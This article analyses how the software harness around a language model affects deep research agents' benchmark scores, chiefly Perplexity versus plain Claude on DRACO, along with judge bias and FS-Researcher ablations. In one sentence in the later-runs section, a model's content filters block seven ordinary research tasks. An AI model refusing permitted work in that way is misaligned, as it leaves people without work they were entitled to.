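# Deep research agents: how the software around a language model changes the quality of its research

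## What a deep research agent is and what it is compared with

A deep research agent is a software product that takes a question, searches the web many times, reads the results and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic each offer one. All of them run on a large language model, and developers can often call the same model, or a close relative, directly. In February 2026, Perplexity's agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, scored well above Claude Opus with web search and code tools on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports. If both used the same or nearly the same model, most of the difference came from the software around it.

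The base model is the trained language model itself, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a web page on its own. The harness is the program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools, selects the text it receives on each call and determines when to stop. Engineers also call it a scaffold, wrapper or orchestration layer. In their survey of agents, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair of model and harness, A = ⟨M, H⟩. They divide the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context, the control loop, the actions available to it, the notes and files kept between calls, and the checks on its work.

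Many questions don't need a deep research agent. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as deep research only if the answer takes many separate pieces of information and real reasoning to find, process or combine them. The rough threshold is ten minutes of work for an ideal human expert. Listing the papers accepted at one conference doesn't qualify because it takes little reasoning, but listing the Oscar-winning films that run 80 to 95 minutes and are based on books by women does, unless someone has already published that list. A question's difficulty therefore depends partly on what the search engine can reach.

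### One question through the loop

An example research question is "Which towns of under 100,000 people have switched their whole bus fleet to battery power, and did it save them money?" Both the question and the findings used with it are invented.

The harness first sends the question to the model with an instruction to draft a plan. The model returns four lines: find the towns, find what the buses cost to buy, find what they cost to run, look for towns that went back to diesel. Then the model writes a search query, and the harness passes it to a search engine, which returns a list of titles and snippets. The model picks three results, and the harness fetches those pages and places their text in the context window, the limited span of text the model can take into account in one call.

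One page is a newspaper story in which a mayor claims that fuel bills halved. Another is a council audit that includes the price of the chargers. The model writes a note on each page and includes its web address. It also reads in the audit that a national grant paid for most of the buses. The plan did not cover funding, so the model adds a fifth line to it about who paid and searches again. After dozens of rounds, the context window is nearly full, and the harness replaces the older pages with a summary, a step called compaction. When the model or the harness ends the search, the model writes the report from its notes and attaches a web address to each claim.

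Any step can fail, and the model causes only some of the failures. If the search engine never returns the audit, the model can reason only from the mayor's claim. If compaction drops the audit's address, the report gives a correct figure with no source.

The makers describe much the same cycle. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) write in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* that Google's agent "formulates queries, reads results, identifies knowledge gaps, and searches again". Perplexity wrote in its launch post, reprinted by Gilbane (2025), that its agent refines the research plan as it learns more about the subject. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT users can edit the plan before the research begins and interrupt the research partway.

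In its developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google estimates that a typical run of the standard agent makes about 80 searches, takes in about 250,000 tokens (word pieces), generates about 60,000, and costs $1 to $3. A run of the larger version, Deep Research Max, might make up to 160 searches, take in 900,000 tokens, and cost $3 to $7. Most runs should finish within 20 minutes, and Google cuts them off at 60.

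### History and current products

Google released the first deep research agent, which Citron (2024) announced on 11 December 2024 in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*. Subscribers selected it from a menu as "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research", a label that names both the base model and the harness. Researchers had already used planning steps and scripted conversations to get longer, better-organised articles from language models, and Java and colleagues treat that work as a precursor.

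OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025. Its agent used a version of the then-unreleased o3 model specially trained for browsing and data analysis, and took 5 to 30 minutes per report (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). Perplexity launched on 14 February and promised a report in two to four minutes. Two days later, Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote that the three products "all do effectively the same thing". xAI offered a version with its Grok model soon after. Anthropic added a tool called Research to Claude on 15 April (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

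By late 2026, deep research products did not always run on their makers' newest models. ChatGPT's deep research uses OpenAI's latest model by default, though a user can pick an older one. Google's two current agents date from April 2026, and *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes both as built with Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Max using more computation on each report. In November 2026 Google's documentation still listed those two agents, while its sample code for an ordinary follow-up call used Gemini 4 Argon. Comparing either agent with Gemini 4 Argon therefore mixes the effect of a different harness with the effect of a newer model. Equivalent models that can be called directly include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

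### The plain model also runs in a loop

In most of these comparisons, the baseline is a plain model with tools, meaning a model called through its maker's interface with web search and code execution switched on. A table from Google contrasts a standard Gemini model, which goes from "generate" to "output" in seconds, with an agent that plans, searches, reads and iterates for minutes. Its description of the standard model is fair for a chatbot replying from memory but poor for this baseline.

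According to Anthropic, when a developer adds web search to a request, Claude decides when to search, Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and the cycle can repeat many times before Claude gives its final answer. Anthropic calls this a "server-side agentic loop". OpenAI separates simple lookup, where the model passes the user's query to the search tool and relays the response, from agentic search, where a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) manages the searching. For multi-step research, OpenAI now points developers to GPT-6.2 Astra, an ordinary model, with a search tool and its reasoning effort set to high or very high.

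Users had noticed the overlap earlier. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, described ChatGPT doing an "often unreasonable amount of work" to find an answer without a deep research mode.

So every comparison here is between a thin harness and a thick one, though how thin varies a good deal. Anthropic's sample request allows at most 10 searches and 4,096 output tokens, while a typical Google run uses 80 searches and 60,000 output tokens. A developer can raise Anthropic's sample limits, but a benchmark that left them unchanged would measure the effect of the limits as much as the effect of the software.

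### The three set-ups in benchmarks

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 144 research questions and grouped the systems by who supplies the search and who supplies the research procedure. The scores below are a selection from the paper, and each is the percentage of the expected knowledge that a report covered.

| Set-up | Search comes from | Procedure comes from | Selected scores |
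|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | the product's maker | the product's maker | o3 Deep Research 49.5; Perplexity Sonar Deep Research 46.1; Qwen Deep Research 35.2 |
| Model with native search | the model's maker | the model, inside a minimal loop | Claude Opus 5 57.0; Grok 4.5 51.0; Sonar Reasoning Pro 44.8; Qwen3.8 Max 36.5 |
| Outside framework plus model | the researchers (a frozen copy of Wikipedia) | the researchers | Qwen3.8 Max 47.9; DeepSeek V4 Flash 42.6; Gemma 4 31B 32.0 |

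A model with native search ranked first, ahead of every finished product. This is weak evidence of what a product adds, because o3 is an early-2025 model and the list had no Claude product to compare with Claude Opus 5. Within the outside framework, where every model had the same search source, procedure and budget, the scores of seven models still spanned 16 points, so the choice of base model clearly matters.

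Qwen3.8 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears twice under the same name. It scored 36.5 with its native search and 47.9 in Huang and colleagues' framework. They built their questions and grading criteria from Wikipedia, and their framework searches only Wikipedia, while the native version could search the whole web. Some of the 11-point gap, perhaps a lot of it, may therefore come from restricting the search to the right source. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the framework's research procedure.

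### What can differ between two set-ups

The Qwen pair differed in search source and procedure at once. The full list of suspects is longer:

- The model version, as with Google's April agents and its newer models. A product may also run a specially trained variant that nobody can call separately.
- The retriever, meaning the search component that returns documents for a query. It covers which pages are in the index, how it ranks them, and which sites somebody has blocked.
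- The tools besides search, such as a code interpreter, a visual browser or access to uploaded files.
- The prompt, in particular the standing instructions that the harness adds to the user's question.
- The token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write on one task. OpenAI found that its agent's pass rate on expert tasks rose as it allowed more tool calls.
- The effort setting, which makes a model reason for longer or shorter before it answers.
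- Context handling: when the harness compacts, what it keeps, and whether notes survive outside the context window.
- The number of attempts. On GAIA, a set of real-world questions with checkable answers, OpenAI's first agent averaged 67.4% with one try per question and 72.6% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 tries.
- The format of the report. A long report with a section for every sub-question has more chances to mention whatever a grader is looking for.

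Several of these are numbers in a configuration file that a developer using the plain model could change in a minute. Others, especially the retriever, may be available only to the product's maker. When a product beats a plain model, it matters a lot which kind caused the difference.

### Short answers and graded reports

Benchmarks for these systems come in two kinds. One kind, which includes GAIA and BrowseComp, has short answers that a grader can check against a key. OpenAI wrote each BrowseComp question by starting from a known fact and working backwards to a question that makes it hard to find. DeepSearchQA, which Google released with its December 2025 agent, differs slightly because its 900 tasks across 17 fields call for complete sets of answers. A system therefore loses marks both for missing items (recall) and for wrong ones (precision).

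Questions with short, checkable answers are easy to score, but a system that searches the web may find the answer key. OpenAI found the GAIA answers "widely leaked online" and blocked several sites before running its test. Scores from two harnesses with different block lists aren't directly comparable. Short-answer questions also don't test whether a system can write a report.

The other kind of benchmark, which includes DeepResearch Bench and DRACO, grades the report itself. No single correct report exists, so a language model, called the judge model, usually reads the report and decides whether it meets each criterion in a rubric. The criteria are often weighted. DeepResearch Bench scores comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well the report follows its instructions. Java and colleagues distrust that approach because a model's overall impression of a report mixes substance with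 style. They prefer to break a report into its factual claims and grade those.

DRBench Pro uses an unusually explicit version of the procedure. For each question, Huang and colleagues take a topic, ten branches leading out from it and the chains of linked subjects along each branch. Each link becomes a criterion, such as whether the report covers the relation between a person and a company, and each question has about 300 criteria. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and partial satisfaction counts as zero. From these marks, breadth (B) measures how many of the branches the report covers, and depth (D) measures how far it follows the chains, with reduced credit beyond a missing link. The overall score for a question is their geometric mean, S = √(B × D), which is lower than a simple average when breadth and depth differ. For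 example, a breadth of 0.2 and a depth of 0.8 give 0.4 rather than 0.5.

Huang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 criteria from 12 reports and got an agreement score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89. Two other judge models scored 0.87 and 0.84. The judges agreed well with the labels on whether a report covers a given point, but this comparison doesn't test whether the points were well chosen. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the questions and criteria, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. When the researchers had a different model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the cases from scratch, Claude Opus 5 still led, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The size of the effect is uncertain because ten cases are few, but a gap of two or three points between systems on a graded-report benchmark could come from who wrote the rubric.

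## Perplexity Deep Research and Claude Opus on the DRACO benchmark

DRACO (Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness and Objectivity) is a graded-report benchmark from Perplexity, which also sells one of the products tested. In *DRACO*, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran Perplexity Deep Research on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and also ran each model by itself with only web search and code execution. Scores range from 0 to 100.

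| Set-up | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 67.2 | 70.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain model with tools | 46.7 | 59.8 | 13.1 |
| Gap | 20.5 | 10.7 | |

Perplexity Deep Research outscored plain Opus both times, but its lead roughly halved when the model improved, so how much the harness adds depends on which model it is running. Plain Opus 4.6 also scored slightly higher than Google's agent (59.0) and much higher than OpenAI's two agents, which scored 52.1 with o3 and 41.9 with the smaller o4-mini.

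Zhong and colleagues take the gap as a sign of "the importance of agent orchestration beyond the base model". Orchestration normally means how a harness plans and directs the work, but the two set-ups differed in much more than that.

### Tasks from Perplexity's own users

Perplexity started from 1,000 difficult English-language requests that people had typed into its product in September and October 2025. It found them by looking for cases where the user had given an answer a thumbs-down or had sounded unhappy afterwards. A language model removed personal details, then made each request more exact by adding things like a professional role, a date range, rival companies to compare or a format for the answer.

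One task began as a fragment about the size of the industrial automation market, with notes on robot adoption, government initiatives and the major players. The final version covers Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, and the report has to give the size of the market in dollars, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the contracts that Siemens and ABB won in two named developments, three implications for a sales rep, and an appendix of links. Other tasks are much narrower. In one, the system has to identify who designed three treehouses for a 2008 exhibition at Longwood Gardens and find a source from the time that describes the design.

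After an automatic filter and a check by Perplexity's in-house experts, 100 tasks remained. They cover ten domains, in proportions that roughly match Perplexity's traffic. Finance has 20 tasks, while law and the "needle in a haystack" domain, which includes the treehouses, have six each.

### The rubrics

Twenty-six specialists, including medical professionals, attorneys and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. An expert usually took 45 to 60 minutes to write a first draft, and a second expert proposed changes. Perplexity then ran its own product on the task. If the product scored above 90%, the task went back to the first expert as too easy or too leniently marked. This happened to about 45% of the tasks.

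The average rubric has 39.3 criteria: 20.5 on factual accuracy, 8.6 on breadth and depth of analysis, 5.6 on presentation and 4.8 on citations. Most describe something a good report should contain, but 415 of the benchmark's 3,934 criteria describe a fault and carry a negative weight.

The average DRACO rubric has 20.1 positive criteria for factual accuracy and only 0.4 negative ones. The judge model receives the report and one criterion at a time, and cannot look anything up. The factual accuracy score therefore mostly measures coverage, meaning how many of the facts on the experts' list the report states correctly. A report usually loses no points for an invented figure that no criterion mentions. In the comparison, a better search engine could raise a system's score a lot even if its model reasoned no better.

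### The scoring formula

For each criterion *i*, the judge decides whether the report meets it. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w*ᵢ be the criterion's weight. The score for a task is

S = 100 × max(0, min(1, Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ max(0, *w*ᵢ)))

The numerator adds up the weights of all the criteria the report meets, including the negative weights for faults. The denominator adds up only the positive weights, which is the most a report could earn. The max and min keep the result between 0 and 100.

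Here is an invented rubric for the question about battery buses:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the saving per bus found in the council's audit | +20 | yes | +20 |
| Weighs the cost of the chargers against the fuel saving | +10 | no | 0 |
| Compares the towns in a table | +5 | yes | +5 |
| Cites the audit itself | +5 | yes | +5 |
| States as fact the mayor's claim that fuel bills halved | −10 | yes | −10 |

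The report earns 20 points and the positive weights add up to 40, so it scores 50. Without the mayor's claim, it would score 75. Penalties in medicine are far larger, reaching −500 for a dangerous recommendation, which is enough to reduce a task's score to zero.

Zhong and colleagues also report a pass rate, which is the share of criteria the report got right, ignoring their weights. In the example, that is three out of five. The product led the plain model on this measure by 20.7 points with Opus 4.5 and 9.7 with Opus 4.6, so the choice of weights explains little of the gap.

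### What each system had to work with

Perplexity tested its own product through the live service behind its public website, with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 as the base model. The upgraded product pairs Claude with Perplexity's own search engine and sandbox for running code, according to WrittenlyHub's *Perplexity Claims Top Accuracy for Deep Research, Open-Sources New DRACO Benchmark*. For Google and OpenAI, the researchers tested the deep research agents that the companies offer to developers, using Google's December 2025 version and OpenAI's June 2025 version.

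Anthropic doesn't offer its Research tool to developers in that way, so Zhong and colleagues called Claude directly and switched on Anthropic's web search and code execution. They published their prompt, and several of its instructions would probably have lowered Claude's score on this benchmark.

The prompt lists tools for searching, running code and editing files, but none for opening a page. The sandbox had no internet access, so Claude couldn't fetch a page with code either. The search tool returned addresses, titles and snippets, and Claude's instructions were to try more specific searches if the snippets lacked an important detail.

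They also told Claude to "Go DEEP not broad", although DRACO awards points for breadth. They asked it to end with an explanation of its research process and key findings, an "Exact Answer", and its confidence as a percentage. That format suits a benchmark with short, checkable answers and works well enough for the treehouse task, but it doesn't suit a market report with tables and an appendix. Perplexity had already added a format to many of the tasks, so Claude would often have had conflicting instructions about what to write.

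Zhong and colleagues don't report an effort setting or a token limit for Claude, so readers can't tell whether the plain model was run at maximum effort or how close it came to any limit.

### Where the product's lead came from

The table below breaks the scores down by domain. The last column gives the product's lead when both set-ups used the older model.

| Domain | Product, Opus 4.6 | Plain Opus 4.6 | Gap | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
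|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 71.0 | 48.5 | +22.5 | +19.2 |
| Shopping | 64.7 | 51.9 | +12.8 | +25.0 |
| Academic | 82.8 | 72.0 | +10.8 | +23.9 |
| Technology | 63.1 | 53.2 | +9.9 | +25.5 |
| Personalized assistant | 63.8 | 55.2 | +8.6 | +23.5 |
| UX design | 62.4 | 54.3 | +8.1 | +25.3 |
| Medicine | 80.5 | 72.5 | +8.0 | +7.7 |
| Law | 90.2 | 88.6 | +1.6 | +11.0 |
| General knowledge | 66.3 | 67.0 | −0.7 | +18.6 |
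| Needle in a haystack | 58.1 | 66.2 | −8.1 | +11.0 |

Finance accounts for about 4.5 of the 10.7 points by which Perplexity Deep Research led overall, because it makes up a fifth of the tasks and has a gap of 22.5 points. In most domains the gap shrank a lot when the model improved, but in finance it grew slightly. The improvement in Opus 4.6 apparently didn't make up for whatever the product does for finance questions.

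Access to documents is a likely explanation for the gap. Finance rubrics are the longest in the benchmark, with an average of 47.6 criteria, 27.7 of which are facts. Many finance tasks depend on figures from company filings, which may be in a table deep inside a long document. A system that can open the filing, or whose search engine has indexed it well, will find the figure, but a model working from snippets may miss it. Nobody has tested this explanation on DRACO, but it fits the size of the gap and the fact that a newer model didn't close it.

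In law, by contrast, both set-ups scored around 90. One of the tasks is to define an independent director under the NASDAQ stock exchange's rules and list who qualifies. The answer is in a public rulebook that any search engine should find.

The plain model's 8.1-point lead on needle-in-a-haystack tasks comes from only six tasks. A single task can move the average for such a domain by up to 17 points, so one bad report could produce the whole lead. The product also scored 68.4 in this domain with the older model, ten points more than with the newer one. It's hard to see why a better model would make it so much worse at finding obscure facts, so some of this is probably chance. The "Exact Answer" format may also have helped the plain model here, though it usually doesn't.

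The product also did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 in technology, general knowledge and the personalized assistant tasks, while the plain model improved in all ten domains. Perplexity launched its upgraded product on Opus 4.5 in February 2026, and the paper with the Opus 4.6 results came out the same month, so the company may not have had time to adjust its prompts and settings to the new model. If so, the 10.7-point gap understates what the harness could add to Opus 4.6.

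The four grading axes give another view of the same reports:

| Axis | Product, Opus 4.6 | Plain Opus 4.6 | Gap | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 67.9 | 57.9 | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Breadth and depth | 66.0 | 57.3 | 8.7 | 37.4 |
| Presentation | 90.3 | 73.8 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Citations | 64.6 | 56.2 | 8.4 | 20.4 |

With Opus 4.6, the gap is widest in presentation, which includes structure, readability and tone. A prompt asking for an "Exact Answer" and a confidence percentage would lower scores the most here, and a developer could fix that by rewriting a few lines. But only about one criterion in seven concerns presentation. By a rough calculation from the pass rates and the number of criteria on each axis, presentation accounts for about 15% of the overall gap and facts for about 60%, so even a perfectly formatted report from the plain model would have left most of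 the gap.

Breadth changed the most between the two models. With Opus 4.5, the product scored 73.1 for breadth and the plain model 35.7, but the product also produced more than twice as much text (14,314 output tokens against 6,174). With Opus 4.6, the two produced nearly the same amount (8,807 and 8,143), and the breadth gap fell to 8.7 points. The product's breadth score dropped by seven points as its output got shorter. Some of the large gap with Opus 4.5 may therefore reflect longer reports. Length isn't enough by itself, though, since Google's agent produced 22,066 output tokens per task and scored 59.9 for breadth.

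### Volume of reading

One might expect a deep research product to win by reading far more. On DRACO it didn't read far more than plain Claude.

| System | Input tokens per task | Output tokens per task | Seconds per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Opus 4.6 | 778,711 | 8,807 | 245 | 70.5 |
| Plain Opus 4.6 | 691,338 | 8,143 | 193 | 59.8 |
| Perplexity, Opus 4.5 | 768,555 | 14,314 | 460 | 67.2 |
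| Plain Opus 4.5 | 669,389 | 6,174 | 178 | 46.7 |
| Google's agent | 315,548 | 22,066 | 592 | 59.0 |
| OpenAI's agent, o3 | 44,587 | 24,944 | 1,808 | 52.1 |

With Opus 4.6, Perplexity Deep Research processed about 13% more text than the plain model and took 52 seconds longer. With Opus 4.5, it processed about 15% more, but the score gap between the product and the plain model was twice as large. The amount of text alone can't explain that difference. It also can't explain why plain Opus 4.6 scored practically the same as Google's agent despite using more than twice as many input tokens.

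These counts are a poor guide to how many different pages a system read. In an agent loop, the model usually rereads its whole context on every call, so a page retrieved early may be counted many times. One system with 700,000 input tokens might have read thirty full documents, while another with the same count might have read a few hundred snippets repeatedly.

### The same reports under three judges

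Zhong and colleagues had three language models grade all the reports. They chose Gemini 3 Pro as the main judge after an internal study of how well different models agreed with human graders. The other two judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Judge | Product, Opus 4.6 | Plain Opus 4.6 | Gap | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.5 | 59.8 | 10.7 | 20.5 |
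| GPT-5.2 | 50.4 | 42.7 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 5.4 | 11.6 |

Every judge scored Perplexity Deep Research higher, and its lead shrank under each of them when the model improved. Both findings look solid, but the size of the lead is much less certain, because the headline figure of 10.7 is twice the lead measured when Sonnet 4.5 judged the same reports.

GPT-5.2 was a harsher grader, and low scores leave less room for large gaps. The product scored 18% higher than the plain model under both GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but only 8% higher under Sonnet. Sonnet gave the two plain Claude models 10 and 12 points more than Gemini had, but gave the two versions of the product only 3 to 5 points more. Sonnet is a Claude model and may favour text by Claude. Since Claude also wrote the product's reports, that bias would explain the difference only if Perplexity's harness made them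 read less like Claude's usual writing. This is possible, but the published scores don't show whether it happened.

Zhong and colleagues report that the ranking of the systems was stable across all three judges, but this holds only for the top four places. Lower down, plain Opus 4.5 was 5.4 points behind OpenAI's o3 agent under Gemini, level with it under GPT-5.2, and 9.3 points ahead under Sonnet. The gaps between the top systems also varied. Under Gemini, Perplexity's product with the older model beat the newer model alone by 7.4 points, but under the other two judges it led by only 0.6 and 0.2 points. By those two judges' grading, upgrading the model improved the score about as much as adding Perplexity's harness to the old one.

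The published error margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points measure only how much one judge's scores varied over five gradings of the same reports. A different judge, a different set of 100 tasks or a fresh run of each agent could each change the results by more than that.

### Whether the result is evidence for orchestration

A team at Perplexity wrote the test with Jeremy Yang, an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, according to *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* from the school's AI Institute. Perplexity also chose the settings for its competitors and ran them. This is a good reason to look for bias, though some of the design choices worked against Perplexity.

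The tasks came from users who were unhappy with Perplexity's answers, so they lean towards questions that its product answered poorly. Under the 90% check, experts also revised any task that was easy only for Perplexity, but they would have left a task that was easy only for Claude unchanged. Both choices should have lowered Perplexity's score relative to its competitors'.

Other choices probably helped Perplexity. The unhappy users were complaining about the autumn 2025 version of the product, but the test used the version from February 2026. Companies work on what users complain about, so the newer version may have improved on this sort of question. Zhong and colleagues also rewrote the tasks, and they decided what to add by studying behaviour on Perplexity's own product, where requests with more context and a clearer scope tended to turn out well. This moved the tasks towards a form that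 was known to suit Perplexity. It's hard to say whether all the choices together helped or hurt Perplexity.

The baseline is a bigger problem than the tasks. Plain Claude had a prompt written for short answers, no listed tool for opening pages, and an unknown effort setting. None of these is inherent to a plain model with tools. A developer who wanted a good report would ask for one, and Anthropic gives the model a page-fetching tool when it runs DRACO. Some part of the 10.7 points therefore comes from how Zhong and colleagues set up the plain model, rather than from what a deep research product can do that a plain model can't.

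The study also included no ablation. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the systems differ in their tools, search and browsing, which makes it difficult to attribute a score to any particular part, and they leave "targeted ablation studies" to future work. It would be easy to run plain Opus 4.6 again with a prompt that asks for a cited report, and again with a tool that opens pages. A third test would connect Perplexity's search engine to plain Claude, which only Perplexity could easily do. If that closed most of the gap, the search engine would be the main explanation, but if the gap remained, the case for orchestration would be much stronger.

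DRACO is decent evidence that Perplexity's whole system wrote better reports, by these rubrics, than Claude did with that prompt and those tools, but it is weak evidence that orchestration in particular made the difference. Most of the gap comes from missing facts, and finance contributes more to it than any other domain. Better search and page access would explain both findings at least as well as better planning.

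### Later runs of plain Claude models

Anthropic has since run its newer models on DRACO and reported much higher scores. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published results, lists 77.7 for Opus 4.7 and 80.4 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 reached 88.6 in July 2026. All three are plain models with tools. Their scores are on a different scale from the 70.5 of Perplexity's product, so the higher numbers don't show that a plain model has overtaken the product.

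Anthropic kept the scoring formula, the judge's prompt and the five grading runs, but used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge because Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic warns that its scores are "not directly comparable to the paper's headline numbers".

The Claude models also had better conditions than in the original test. They could search, fetch pages, run code and write programs that called their tools, with a limit of one million tokens. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at the maximum effort setting. Anthropic says its test differs from the original paper's only in using a new judge and in how it collects the reports, but the page-fetching tool is another difference.

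The change in how Anthropic collects the reports shows how a small detail in a harness can look like a failure of the model. Anthropic used to have Claude put tags around its final report, and the judge graded the text between them. At high effort settings, Claude sometimes left out the tags, and a complete report was scored as if it were empty. Anthropic now has Claude save the report to a file and grades the file. In control runs, this restored the lost points and didn't change the other scores.

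As a rough estimate, the change of judge accounts for more than half of the 18-point rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, gave plain Opus 4.6's reports 70.1, while Gemini 3 Pro gave the same reports 59.8. The estimate assumes that Opus 4.6, the new judge, is about as generous as Sonnet 4.5. The page-fetching tool, the effort setting and the better model would account for the rest.

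Steel.dev's table contains one clean comparison of a harness setting. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 once with compaction at 200,000 tokens and once without, and the scores were 80.4 and 80.6 respectively. Compaction made practically no difference for this model on these tasks.

The table also includes a result from the Chinese company MiniMax, which ran its M3 model in its own deep research harness and used the same judge as Anthropic. M3 in this harness scored 73.2, below plain Opus 4.7. The scores are on the same scale, but the comparison is loose because each company ran its own system.

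Opus 4.8's results show most clearly why DRACO scores from different test setups shouldn't be compared directly. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers, ran Opus 4.8 on DRACO while testing Fusion, its system for merging several models' answers. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge and set its own tools and token budget. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8, which is 21.6 points below Anthropic's figure for the same model and a point below Zhong and colleagues' score for Opus 4.6, a model two versions older. The 21.6-point difference is twice the gap between Perplexity's product and plain Opus 4.6. The highest-scoring single model in OpenRouter's test, Claude Fable 5, got 65.3, but on only 93 of the 100 tasks because its content filters blocked the other seven.

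In Steel.dev's table, Perplexity's product has scores only from Gemini 3 Pro, the judge which is no longer available. Someone would have to run both Perplexity's product and a plain Claude model again, and grade them with the same judge, to find out whether Perplexity's product still scores higher.

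## Gemini 2.5 Pro in three harnesses: planning, notes and report writing

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three setups of Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepResearch Bench in *FS-Researcher*, published in the same month as the DRACO results. They ran the model with only a search tool, inside Google's own deep research product, and inside their own harness, also called FS-Researcher.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro with | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Following instructions | Readability |
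|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a search tool only | 31.90 | 31.75 | 24.61 | 40.24 | 32.76 |
| Google's product | 49.71 | 49.51 | 49.45 | 50.12 | 50.00 |
| FS-Researcher | 52.51 | 51.25 | 55.03 | 52.38 | 50.77 |

Google's harness added 17.8 points and FS-Researcher another 2.8. The insight score rose the most, from 24.61 to 55.03. Zhu and colleagues' ablations of their own harness give some idea of which parts matter.

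### How RACE scores a report

The overall score comes from a procedure called RACE, which Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, designed for their 100 research tasks. For each task, a judge model decides how much weight each of the four qualities in the table should have, and writes detailed criteria under each. It then reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. If the weighted totals are *R* for the report and *R*ref for the reference, the score is

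S = 100 × *R* / (*R* + *R*ref)

A report that earns the same marks as the reference report scores 50, and one that earns half as many scores 33.3. Du and colleagues added the reference because judge models that read one report at a time tended to give every report high marks.

The reference reports came from Google's Deep Research in April 2025, when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score of 49.71 is therefore close to 50 almost by construction. It is more informative to turn the formula around. The plain model's reports earned roughly 47% of the reference's marks overall and 33% of its marks for insight, while FS-Researcher's earned about 111% and 122%. (These are approximate, because the published scores are averages over tasks.)

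The RACE judge doesn't open any sources. A second procedure, FACT, pairs each statement in a report with the page it cites, fetches the page and asks a model whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and "effective citations" is the number that pass per report.

### How FS-Researcher gathers and writes

FS-Researcher keeps its material in files because a long search overflows the context window. Two agents share the files, and both run on the same base model.

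The first agent, the Context Builder, only does research. It breaks the question into topics and lists them in an index file, which serves as its table of contents and to-do list. Then it searches the web, saves the pages it reads in one folder, and writes notes in another, revising the index as it learns more. Every statement in the notes cites a saved page. For a question about the world's ten strongest insurance companies, it made a folder for each company, with separate notes on dividends, credit ratings and business in China.

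At the end of a session, the Context Builder goes through a fixed checklist, which includes checking whether it can think of a question that the notes don't answer. It writes any gaps in a log, and it starts the next session by inspecting the files. In a task on driver-assistance systems, it logged in the first session that the UN regulations were missing. It couldn't fetch them in the second session, and in the third it filled the gap from secondary summaries. In a single long run, compaction could easily have removed the note about the missing regulations.

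The second agent, the Report Writer, has no web access and works only from the notes. It writes an outline in its first session and one section in each later session, opening only the notes it needs. It checks each section before moving on, then checks the whole report and reopens any section that fails. Its checklists partly cover style, including whether a section lists facts without explaining why they matter, whether a table would present a comparison better, and whether the report includes its key takeaways.

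### Removing parts and adding rounds

Zhu and colleagues ran the ablations with GPT-5 as the base model.

| Version of FS-Researcher | RACE | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.76 | 54.44 |
| No to-do lists or logs, and one flat file of notes | 48.69 | 46.49 |
| Whole report written in one go, from the same notes | 47.63 | 45.64 |
| One agent that searches and writes in the same session | 42.41 | 37.55 |

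The biggest loss came from merging the two agents. Zhu and colleagues think an agent doing both jobs starts writing before it has read enough. That's plausible, but the merged agent also did less work. It had three sessions in total, whereas the complete system had three for research and no limit on sessions for writing.

All three losses may also be slightly too large. Zhu and colleagues say they ran their analyses on ten randomly chosen tasks, but the losses are measured from 52.76, the complete system's score on all 100. The complete system scored 51.18 on the ten tasks with the same research budget, so if the ablations used those ten, each loss is overstated by about 1.6 points.

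Writing the report in one go is the most useful ablation here, because the Report Writer still had the same notes. Its score fell by between 3.6 and 5.1 points, so the writing procedure alone is worth several points on this benchmark.

More research was worth less. On the ten tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave the Context Builder three, five or ten sessions:

| Research sessions | Saved sources | Report length (characters) | Model cost per question | RACE |
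|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 21,306 | $6.10 | 51.18 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 25,095 | $8.16 | 52.37 |
| 10 | 38.8 | 29,245 | $12.54 | 53.05 |

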